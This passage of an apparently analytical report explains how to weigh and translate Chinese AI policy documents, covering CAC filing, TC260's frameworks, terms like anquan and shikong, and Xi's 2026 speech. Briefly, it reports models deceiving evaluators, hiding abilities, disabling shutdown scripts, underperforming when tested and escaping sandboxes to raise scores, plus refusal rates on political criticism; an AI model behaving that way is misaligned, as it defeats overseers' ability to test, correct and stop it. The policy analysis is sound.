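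Officials have a career incentive to carry out action plans, because their superiors judge them partly on whether they do. The NDRC's July 2026 plan has eight parts, ranging from sharing data and computing power to cooperating on safety, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a digest by a state engineering centre, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. The plan gives foreign governments an idea of what China may offer, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

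Think-tank reports often disagree with documents from other institutions, which is one reason not to treat any of them as the state's position. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. By then, TC260 had already devoted a separate governing principle to loss of control. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) builds mainly on CAICT's own earlier papers and proposes a plan of action for companies. CAICT is an influential adviser, but the ministry may not adopt its proposal.

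Newspaper articles are also easy to misread. In 2025 foreign readers took a piece connected with the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, as an official rebuke to the American chipmaker Nvidia. *_China_Chatbot_26*, a newsletter by Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, explained that the paper had not rebuked Nvidia. An article's authority in a Party newspaper depends partly on its author, page and section.

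A leader's speech obliges officials to respond, but they need the staff and powers to do so. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leader's endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". The paper is discussing talks with the United States, but its argument applies equally to China's domestic policy.

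### The AI law that scholars keep writing

Scholars' drafts look much like bills. They have numbered articles, definitions and penalties, and the scholars who write them often advise the government. By April 2026, groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University had each published one. Caixin's November article also includes a Zhejiang University version among its keywords.

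The drafts propose different kinds of law. The first two are about 30 pages each and are meant to regulate the whole field. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short basic law and three separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. His group would ban some uses, including the manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. It would treat AI in courts, schools, hiring and health care as high-risk, along with systems capable of "social mobilization". Four articles would limit how the state uses AI.

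It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. In 2025, AI Safety in China interpreted the official legislative plans as showing no rush to legislate. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe", while legal scholars were publishing many papers on what such a law should contain. Official language then began to change. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. In November, after an NDRC press conference, Caixin reported that China would accelerate the legislation itself.

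Caixin's headline describes the planned law as both "foundational" and "comprehensive". "Foundational" suits Nanjing's short basic law and "comprehensive" suits the longer drafts, so the headline probably doesn't settle which form the law will take. When a government bill appears, the Standing Committee will normally read it three times and publish drafts for comment. Until then, the scholars' drafts are evidence of which ideas Chinese lawyers can argue for in public. The articles limiting the state's own use of AI are interesting for that reason, even if no ministry ever adopts them.

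### Reading a regulation from draft to final text

The 2026 rules on AI companions show how to weigh a new document step by step. They cover services that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual girlfriend or a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. The CAC published a draft in December 2025.

An analyst first checks who issued the text. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version of April 10, 2026. Joint signatures take longer to collect but make a rule stronger, because each agency that signs has accepted the wording and can enforce it in its own field. A ministry that did not sign may have had no interest in the rule or objected to it.

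The issuers' legal authority limits what they can require. The companion rules are a departmental regulation, and China's Legislation Law doesn't let a ministry impose new duties on citizens or companies without a basis in a higher law or a State Council decision. The first article of a regulation normally names the laws it is based on. If a draft goes well beyond those laws, lawyers will object, and the ministry may have to back down.

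A draft is easy to identify in Chinese because the words for "draft for comment" appear in brackets after the title, but headlines can easily omit them. The final version, published months later, may impose different duties, yet foreign reports on it tend to get less attention than reports on the draft.

In this case, the final text differed a good deal from the draft. The December draft covered all "human-like" AI. The final version covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and it exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. Under the final text, the provider is to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC also added childcare and support for special populations to the list of uses it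 encourages, and the word "promotion" to the title of the second chapter.

On protecting children, however, the final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft had a single "minor mode", while the final rules require several for different age groups. Providers need a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not offer virtual partners, virtual family members or similar intimate relationships to any minor. A new clause bans content that might teach children bad habits, provoke extreme emotions in them or lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour.

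AI Safety in China had expected the CAC to drop requirements that companies would find hard to carry out at scale, and interprets the changes that way. This is plausible, because a service with millions of users would need a large staff on call to take over conversations, while blocking a category of product for minors costs much less. But the two texts don't show who asked for the changes. To find out, an analyst would need the comments that companies submitted or an interview with someone who took part. The changes also leave an adult in crisis with a weaker claim to speak to a human than under the draft.

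Chinese regulators don't always give way to industry between the draft and final text of a rule. The draft of the ethics rules asked institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but the industry ministry and its partners deleted those words from the final version.

The last steps are to find out who enforces the rule and what officials and companies do after it is published. The companion rules took effect on July 15, 2026, so they have been enforceable for less than five months. The CAC often enforces rules through campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month national campaign on the misuse of AI, and a similar one aimed at companion apps would show that it took the new rules seriously. Changes in the apps are also evidence, and anyone with a Chinese phone number can check whether an app asks for a user's age or still offers a virtual boyfriend to a 15-year-old.

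Ng pointed out that China often tries a policy locally before extending it to the whole country. She identified six provincial jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These policies mainly promoted the industry, with some provisions on ethics and safety testing. A local experiment is therefore a reason to watch for a national rule, though many experiments are never extended nationwide.

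### Filing a chatbot with the CAC

The CAC approves services offered to the public rather than the models behind them. The interim measures on generative AI apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A company can therefore train a model, let its own engineers use it and sell it abroad without filing anything under these measures. It has to file when it launches a service in China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category regulators interpret broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

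The company first assesses its own service, using a method that TC260 published in a technical document in February 2024 and that later became a recommended national standard. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. It draws at least 1,000 of them to test the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also checks samples of its training data and tests whether the model refuses the questions it should refuse and answers the ones it should answer.

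The company then sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, together with material such as its question bank and its list of blocked keywords. Officials there test the service themselves and pass the file to the national CAC. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a number. A company that builds a product on somebody else's filed model usually goes through a simpler registration with the provincial office.

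Filing, or *bei'an*, works like a licence in practice, because officials test the service before launch and can delay it for months. The Chinese word means putting something on record, which makes the procedure sound like a notification. A filing number doesn't show that a model is free of severe risks. Most of the 31 risk types concern what the chatbot says, from forbidden political content to discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. A company can pass without anyone having tested whether the model could help make a weapon or evade its developer's control.

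This matters for arguments about who is ahead in regulating AI. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects that American proposals treat China as the last country to join a system that others must build, even though it already has extensive rules on assessment, filing and standards. Those rules exist, but the proposal she criticises, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, begins with independent evaluators inside the companies that develop frontier models. China's filing system starts much later, when a service reaches the public. Reuters found that Beijing had not proposed placing monitors inside companies, though Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

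The same limit also affects the reported talks between Chinese agencies and developers about foreigners downloading model weights. A foreigner who downloads a file isn't a member of the public in mainland China, so the filing rules give the CAC no obvious way to stop the download. Export controls, which the commerce ministry normally administers, are a better fit. In an October 2026 brief on new Chinese controls on AI exports, Concordia AI concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

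### TC260's framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September. It released the first, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), at a forum during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. That version covered risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use. In a passage that foreign safety researchers noticed, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control.

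In version 2.0, of September 2025, TC260 added "derivative" risks to society, such as effects on jobs and ethics, and a set of basic principles for trustworthy AI. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grades depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China, reported that TC260 was already inviting experts to work on a national standard for grading AI applications. The passage on loss of control now included a sudden leap in intelligence, and preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected that principle to human survival.

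TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes as having happened some dangers that TC260 had treated in 2024 only as possibilities it couldn't exclude. The section on risks inherent in models covers systems that obtain permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script or deliberately did worse when they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, which resembles the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that it may develop at a speed and in a direction that people can't foresee or control.

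Most of the new material is about agents, or systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Sections cover agents' permissions, planning, tools and memory, as well as robots and automated hacking. An appendix covers managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar who spoke to China Central Television about the framework, sees this as a structural shift in governance, because an agent's actions in software now have effects in the physical world.

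A reader who looks only for catastrophic risks would still get the wrong impression of the text. In the opening chapter, TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority. The list of risks begins with false output, or "hallucination". It also includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. TC260 favours neither closed nor open models. It criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their safeguards, and open ones because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't repair every copy.

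The framework is good evidence of what officials and experts close to the CAC can agree to put in writing. It is also an early sign of coming standards, as the Carnegie Endowment suggested when version 2.0 came out. Wen expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark, although it isn't mandatory. The framework is poor evidence of what companies do, since it doesn't require any developer to run a test. TC260's attention to a risk also doesn't show how much money or staff any ministry has assigned to it.

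One way to judge such a text is to check whether its ideas reach stronger documents. Loss of control entered the framework in September 2024. The first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, covered current harms but not frontier risks, as AI Safety in China observed. TC260 then made agent safety one of six priorities in its 2026 work plan. It published a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. In May 2026, 20 months after the framework, the joint guidelines on agents named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, though the guidelines are still not a regulation. The idea had also narrowed, since an agent that deletes the wrong files is a much smaller matter than an AI that competes with humans for power.

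### How much influence the experts have

Specialists who have read the same documents disagree about who shapes them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on version 2.0, argues that academics debate AI governance intensely but have limited influence on policy. It also argues that the CAC had grown cautious about binding rules and used TC260's annual updates to stay involved in AI governance. The point about TC260 has held up well, but the one about binding rules looks weaker, since the draft regulation on AI companions appeared about three months later and the final version four months after that.

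Singer, Elmgren and Guest give the experts more credit. Their study of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They describe a group of well-connected people who had worried about catastrophic risk for years and gave their concern a form that suited Chinese politics. The group includes Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The group launched CnAISDA in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris.

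Unlike the British institute, CnAISDA showed few signs of testing models itself, although members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name differs from its English one and means "AI development and safety research network", with development first and no "association". The government avoided choosing one institution over the others by using a network. The most puzzling member is CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry that has little connection to AI and coordinates industry bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support, or may speak for industrial development among the safety specialists.

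They think CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim government support, and that a 2025 speech by Xi may reflect the group's thinking. But they also suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to have a seat in international discussions. As a test, they proposed watching how seriously Chinese leaders would take frontier safety at the World AI Conference that July.

The result was mixed. CnAISDA hosted a full session on development and safety there, with four Turing Award winners, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report on a Chinese technology site. An executive vice-mayor of Shanghai spoke, as did the director of an NDRC research centre, who ranks some way below the head of the NDRC. CAICT led the release of a set of safety commitments for companies, which included new language on frontier risks. The commitments were voluntary and built on a text that CAICT's industry alliance had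 published seven months earlier, so it's hard to say what CnAISDA contributed beyond hosting the session.

Official concern has grown since then, and in July 2026 Xi told the conference that AI should always remain under human control. That doesn't prove that the experts persuaded him, since models that hack their way out of tests would alarm a security ministry even without experts to explain them. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk discussion of Chinese policy, one speaker attributed the change largely to the technology itself and only partly to groups that raised the issue. The same speaker thought officials had put AI safety up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind" about it.

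CnAISDA's members also have influence of their own, which further complicates the question. Xue Lan already advised the State Council before CnAISDA existed, and CAICT would help write standards without it. Singer and his co-authors expect the network to matter mainly through the standing it gives its members. If they are right, a researcher will learn more from finding out whom the CAC invites to comment on a draft than from reading CnAISDA's publications.

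## What the Chinese language demands of researchers

An analyst who knows how much authority a Chinese document carries can still misread it because of one word. Several key terms in Chinese AI policy have more than one English equivalent. The translator's choice can determine whether English readers think Beijing fears runaway machines or political dissent, and whether they think it is promoting better chatbots or pursuing a machine equal to a human mind.

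### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Chinese speakers use it for a safe car, a secure password and the security of the state. In English, "AI safety" suggests accidents and dangerous behaviour by models, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and threats to the nation. The Carnegie researcher Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that official English versions of Chinese AI documents switch between the two terms, not always logically. Jeffrey Ding uses both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

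Whether researchers translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security" affects the claim that Chinese and American developers worry about the same dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed *anquan* commitments, and the English version said these would guarantee "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie saw them as showing a surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies the Party's political language, objected in July 2025 that ten of the 17 had also helped to write a CAC standard on *anquan* that puts political offences at the top of its list of risks. If the word means the same in both texts, the companies promised censorship as well as precautions that Western researchers would recognise.

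An English translation can also hide a trade-off. According to the official translation of Xi Jinping's speech at the July 2026 World AI Conference, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese text uses a stock phrase, 发展与安全并重, which gives equal weight to development (*fazhan*) and safety or security (*anquan*). Someone who read only the English could conclude that Xi had put safety first, when he had repeated the Party's standard formula for balancing it against development. Even specialists can make mistakes with this phrase. Sheehan's note glosses it as equal emphasis on "safety and security", presumably by accident, an error that a reader who knows the word *fazhan* could correct.

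### Loss of control

*Shikong* (失控) means "lose control", and Chinese speakers use it for skidding cars and angry crowds. The word doesn't specify who has lost control of what. "Loss of control" is the usual translation, but not the only one. In Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), a defence spokesman warns in English of "technological runaway", which is probably a translation of *shikong*. A researcher who searched English texts for "loss of control" would miss his remark.

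Some Americans hope to base an agreement with China on this phrase. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes meetings in Shanghai and Beijing to find common ground on loss of control over AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's use of the phrase and presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control.

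Experts who negotiate over such terms have found that the two sides define them differently. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI, and each side has written its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American side has since extended, defines loss of control as the inability of humans to direct or oversee an AI system, and lists deception and self-replication among the causes.

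Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition of "loss of control" in Chinese writing on AI, so he proposed one. Under his definition, people lose control of a system if they can't effectively supervise it and intervene, which is close to the American version. They also lose control if the system merely fails to run as they intended. A delivery robot that drove into a pond because of a bad map would meet this second condition, even if its operator could have switched it off at any moment.

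Li also lists a use of *shikong* from TC260's 2025 framework, where it refers to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that escapes official control and reaches terrorists. English-speaking researchers call that misuse. Two governments could therefore promise to prevent "loss of control" and later disagree about which incidents the promise covered. The English text in the bilingual glossary mistakenly warns of what terrorists could learn "without insufficient management", the opposite of the condition in the Chinese.

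### General-purpose AI or AGI

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) combines *tongyong*, meaning "all-purpose" or "in general use", with the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Translators can render it as general-purpose AI, which includes any current chatbot, or as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Evidence that the Chinese state has made AGI a national goal often depends on which translation is used.

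When the Politburo mentioned general artificial intelligence in April 2023, English-language sources translated the term differently. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* used "general artificial intelligence". *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, a South China Morning Post report by Jiang and Feng, used "AGI" and explained it as a more powerful version of AI. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* used "general artificial intelligence" in its translation and "AGI" in its headline, and cautioned about the term's science-fiction associations in the West.

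The same thing happened in March 2026, when China's new five-year plan included half a sentence on exploring paths for developing *tongyong* AI. A post about it on the forum LessWrong was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. A commenter replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation.

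Specialists who read Chinese also disagree about what *tongyong* AI means. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, put the term first on their list of misconceptions and hold that Chinese writers coined it for the same concept as AGI. Kyle Chan, a RAND researcher, argues in his newsletter High Capacity that officials use it almost interchangeably with plain "AI". His example is a set of measures that Beijing's city government issued in 2023, which have the term in their title but offer the usual support for computing power, data and applications. Chan also quotes a Chinese definition that could support either view. It equates *tongyong* AI with "strong AI" that generalises as people do, but its example is a system that combines text, images and speech, as chatbots already do.

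Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* relies partly on local programmes for *tongyong* AI that began in 2020 and on Shanghai's list of AGI subfields. *Tongyong* AI can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and much of this evidence disappears if the officials meant the second. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* draws on an April 2025 Politburo session to argue instead that China cares about adoption rather than AGI. But the official summary of that session did not use the term in either sense, as Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session.

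The words around the Chinese term help with the dispute, which the term alone can't settle. The five-year plan uses the verb "explore" (探索), which commits officials to much less than a target would. By contrast, the government's AI Plus plan sets adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *PLA Daily translation*, another LessWrong post. The post also summarises a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who found little evidence of a state-led push for AGI but acknowledged that he couldn't see into China's defence sector. Judging by the public documents, he and Chan have the better case.

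### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's keynote at the conference on July 17, 2026, was his most detailed public discussion of AI so far. Sheehan published the official English text the same day with 29 notes of his own. He called the notes a first draft, written before he had read other people's analysis.

In the second of his four main points, Xi called for AI that is safe and under control, and asked countries to take its risks seriously. He repeated his April 2025 call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said they should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others, which Sheehan takes as a criticism of the United States. Near the end, Xi said that the "staggering speed" of AI's progress called for better measures against losing control of it.

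| Official English | Chinese | Closer or alternative rendering | What the English doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "secure and controllable" | 安全可控 | safe and controllable | Officials long used "controllable" for national control of technology |
| "inherent and secondary risks" | 内生和衍生风险 | inherent and derivative risks | The pair probably comes from TC260's 2025 framework |
| "line of security" | 安全底线 | safety bottom line | "Bottom-line thinking" is a theme of national security policy |
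| "always under human control" | 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under humanity's control | Officials have used this wording since 2021 |
| "forestall loss of control" | 失控 | prevent loss of control | The Chinese term also covers industrial accidents |

"Controllable" (*kekong*) is the least reliable evidence of concern about runaway AI. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s officials used it vaguely to mean state control over the technology China depended on. It took on the meaning of human control over AI in the early 2020s, and people now also apply it to industrial systems. When a 2025 essay on national security used the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted it as a sign of concern about loss of control. Because the word has had several meanings, that inference needs other evidence.

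Sheehan thinks the phrase about risks became prominent through TC260's framework of September 2025. The Chinese text of the framework contains the term for "secondary" risks, but the official English translation omits it. Someone who compared only the English versions wouldn't notice that China's leader had borrowed a standards committee's vocabulary.

"Always under human control" has the clearest history. Sheehan traces it to a 2021 statement on AI ethics by the science ministry's expert committee, which Xue Lan chairs. Two years later the phrase appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and officials have repeated it since.

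Sheehan asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a more literal translation of the closing passage of Xi's speech. The official English version has countries "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Claude's version, the faster AI develops, "the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must be improved". Xi therefore tied the pace of precautions to the pace of the technology, a stronger demand than constant refinement. Sheehan doesn't think the official version is fundamentally misleading, but found it striking that Xi ended this way when much of the speech courted developing countries and foreign business.

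Some of the evidence doesn't depend on translation. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in a list. Xi made safety one of his four points.

### Control of machines or control of people

The Party clearly wants political control over what AI systems tell people, but it is less clear whether Xi's remarks on control were about that. Colville argued for a political reading of Chinese "AI safety" a year before the speech. The argument rests on the CAC's test standard for chatbots, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", and on sample test questions partly written by a body central to drafting the standard. In those questions, advocating human rights counts as a possible threat to state power.

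Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied only that the government was working hard to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also promoted official ones. A year later, the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi and the 1989 crackdown but readily assessed Donald Trump.

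Nathan Labenz argued on Cognitive Revolution that Xi's "loss of control" didn't mean only the state's loss of control over its citizens, as a cynic could infer, though he accepted that the Party wants social control. His main argument was that Xi looked like a safety hawk compared with American politicians. That comparison shows how cautious Xi sounded in English, but it doesn't establish what the Chinese phrase meant, and Labenz admitted that he wasn't fully qualified to judge. He also said he was quoting from Sheehan's post, but he read out a question about how to protect "safety" where the official English version in the post has "security".

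Chinese texts suggest that *shikong* ("loss of control") refers to humans losing control of AI, not the Party losing control of speech. The Party has other terms for managing speech, such as 舆论导向, which Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* translates as "information guidance". Xi's phrase for human control uses *renlei*, which means humanity, not the state or the Party. Xue Lan, whose committee published the phrase in 2021, told the newsletter Pekingnology that losing control was the most worrying of three kinds of AI risk, and he listed it separately from misuse.

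Many Chinese experts probably see no conflict between the two readings. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that TC260's 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An AI system that disobeyed its operators would threaten all three.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, takes a middle position in the DigiChina forum. She thinks "loss of control" in the speech probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, and calls it Xi's first known use of the term for AI specifically. But she doubts that it proves concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published a day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

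The wording of the speech therefore suggests that Xi meant control of AI systems, but the rules that companies must follow still mostly concern content. Sheehan warns safety researchers not to read too much into Xi's call for emergency response, because China's first technical document on the subject dealt mainly with content risks. An American negotiator could reasonably believe that Xi is concerned about controlling AI systems without assuming that Chinese regulators already test whether those systems can be controlled.

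### Who translates, and what they choose

Most people who write about Chinese AI policy in English see only what a few projects have translated or summarised. CSET translates government documents in full, with notes on their source and issuers. Its 2026 translation of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which eight government bodies issued together, includes both of the CAC's names in the list of authors.

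DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, focuses on major political events and vocabulary. In 2026 it published specialists' comments on the five-year plan in March and on the Shanghai conference in July. Its *Lexicon* explains how Chinese writers discuss "agentic AI" and which rules already apply to it. China Law Translate, founded by the American legal scholar Jeremy Daum, covers laws, regulations and drafts, where a mistranslated verb can turn a suggestion into a duty. It is unclear how much AI material it has added in 2026.

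Ding's ChinAI, which was still publishing early in 2026, covers more industry reports and essays. His readers vote on what he translates next. In the vote before issue 343, they overwhelmingly chose a report on AI safety and security from CAICT, a ministry's think tank, over "The People who Resist AI", an article about why some Chinese people object to AI. Ding had hoped they would choose the article. He then translated half of a slide version of the report and asked for volunteers to help with the full text.

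In its autumn 2026 briefs, Concordia AI mostly published summaries and analysis rather than full translations. It selects news that bears on severe risks. The headline of its September 10 brief, for instance, was that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

Each selection can be accurate and still give readers a different impression of China. Concordia's subscribers often read about runaway AI, HRIC's about censorship, and CSET's about industrial plans. Someone who followed only one of these sources would probably overestimate how much attention Chinese officials give to its subject.

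Translators also focus on the top leaders. The state media summary of the April 2025 Politburo session has been translated into English at least three times, in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by CSIS, and by Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism. Extra translations help people check disputed words, but the effort spent on the second and third could have gone to two other documents. Texts from provincial regulators, courts and legal journals have far smaller foreign audiences, so they are the most likely to stay in Chinese.

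### Which way news travels faster

Ding observed that Western writing on AI reaches Chinese readers quickly, while the reverse doesn't happen. This observation concerns both speed and volume, and the part about speed no longer holds for the most prominent documents. Xi's speech was available in English, with expert notes, on the day he gave it. Concordia AI published a brief on TC260's 2026 framework nine days after its release. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analysed the 2025 version about a month after its release. In the other direction, Fudan University's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* took up to three weeks to appear.

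These are a few well-known cases. A fair test would compare Chinese and English documents of similar importance, recording whether each was translated into the other language and how long that took.

Ding is probably still right about volume. He found that the CAICT report cited a working paper from a German security centre, an international list of vulnerabilities in language models and Stanford's AI Index. Chinese specialists like those who wrote it can read English sources without waiting for a translator. Few of their Western counterparts can do the same with Chinese sources. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, people who don't read Chinese sometimes assume that nobody in China discusses the risks of AI.

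### How far AI translation helps

Professional-level Chinese takes years to learn, and AI has nearly made that effort unnecessary for translating texts into English. Bishop's newsletter, Sinocism, published the opening of Xi's speech *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026) in a translation that Claude produced and the newsletter edited. The translation reads well and follows the Chinese sentences more closely than the official version does.

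Like any translator, though, Claude had to choose one English word for *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". In a question about how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions, the official English version uses "security", while the Sinocism version uses "safety" with no note about the alternative. A user can ask a model to flag every *anquan* and explain the options, but has to know that the word is ambiguous. Sinocism prints the Chinese beneath each English paragraph, which helps only readers who know some Chinese.

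Finding the right text is harder, and AI can't translate a text until somebody obtains it. Claude didn't help Labenz find English coverage of the Tsinghua safety hub. His staff also looked for a paper on isolating dangerous capabilities inside a model, whose title he had seen on a slide in Shanghai. They tried several Chinese phrasings and concluded that it wasn't online. They couldn't load the CAC's filing website either, apparently because it blocks automated or foreign visitors.

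Some users ask a model for the facts instead of reading the documents. Hung tested how well this works in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (June 2026). He collected 2,990 values for 18 statistics, such as a country's AI patents or the number of AI laws it had passed, across different countries and years from 2010 to 2023. He put the question for each value in three ways to four open-weight models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. He counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure.

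Of the 35,880 answers, 27.4% were correct and 71.8% were confidently wrong. Fewer than one in 1,000 included an admission of ignorance. Mistral had the lowest error rate, at 61.2%, and Llama the highest, at 85.1%. Only 1.8% of answers about the size of a country's models and the computing power used to train them were correct. Asking how a country compared with its regional average lowered the error rate from 75.9% to 67.0%. The Chinese and Western models were about equally accurate overall.

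Hung expected the models to do worst on poorer countries, because they were trained on less text about them. Instead, they were right about African countries 35.1% of the time and European ones 24.4%. His suggestion that the 10% margin favours countries with small numbers seems doubtful, since it allows an error of 1,000 around 10,000 patents but none around five. Zeros may explain more of the gap, since many countries had presumably passed no AI laws, and a model that answers zero gets those right. Hung's other explanation is also plausible. Computing power was the hardest category, and data on it exist for only 22 countries, most of them rich. His results therefore don't show that models have learned more about Africa than about Europe.

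The study tested what four models from 2025 could recall about statistics, and included no Chinese policy texts. It therefore provides little evidence about the best current systems, or about any model that can search the web or read a document the user supplies. There doesn't seem to be a published test of how well models handle Chinese policy texts. A useful one would give models a mix of drafts, final rules, standards and scholars' proposals in Chinese, and require them to identify who issued each and whom it binds. Specialists would grade the answers and how the models handled words such as *anquan* and *shikong*.

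Such a test should also measure refusals. HRIC reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten leading models, some from outside China, for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of requests about more permissive ones. A model that won't write criticism of a Chinese leader may still translate such criticism accurately, but a researcher who asks for a summary of a political dispute should check it for omissions.

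Judging a document's authority depends on knowledge of institutions as much as on language. An AI model with a good archive could trace "always under human control" back to 2021 faster than Sheehan, but someone would still have to ask where the phrase came from. Sheehan asked because he had seen it before.

Foreign researchers who don't speak Chinese are still at the greatest disadvantage in conversation. Labenz listened to Chinese panels in Shanghai through live interpretation. He could follow the broad themes, but after one discussion he had no idea what the speakers had actually said. Prepared speeches were much easier to follow because the organisers had polished the English in advance. But researchers have often travelled to hear an official's unscripted answer, or the hesitation before it, and these have no prepared English version.

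## How researchers get evidence about Chinese AI developers and officials

Few researchers hear Chinese officials give unscripted answers. Most rely on what companies publish and on tests of their models, and add details from stock-exchange filings, job advertisements and official lists. Those with the money and contacts also travel, interview people and join unofficial dialogues. No single method is enough. For example, a test can show that a model resists being shut down, but not whether anyone at the company worries about it.

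### Papers, model cards and company policies

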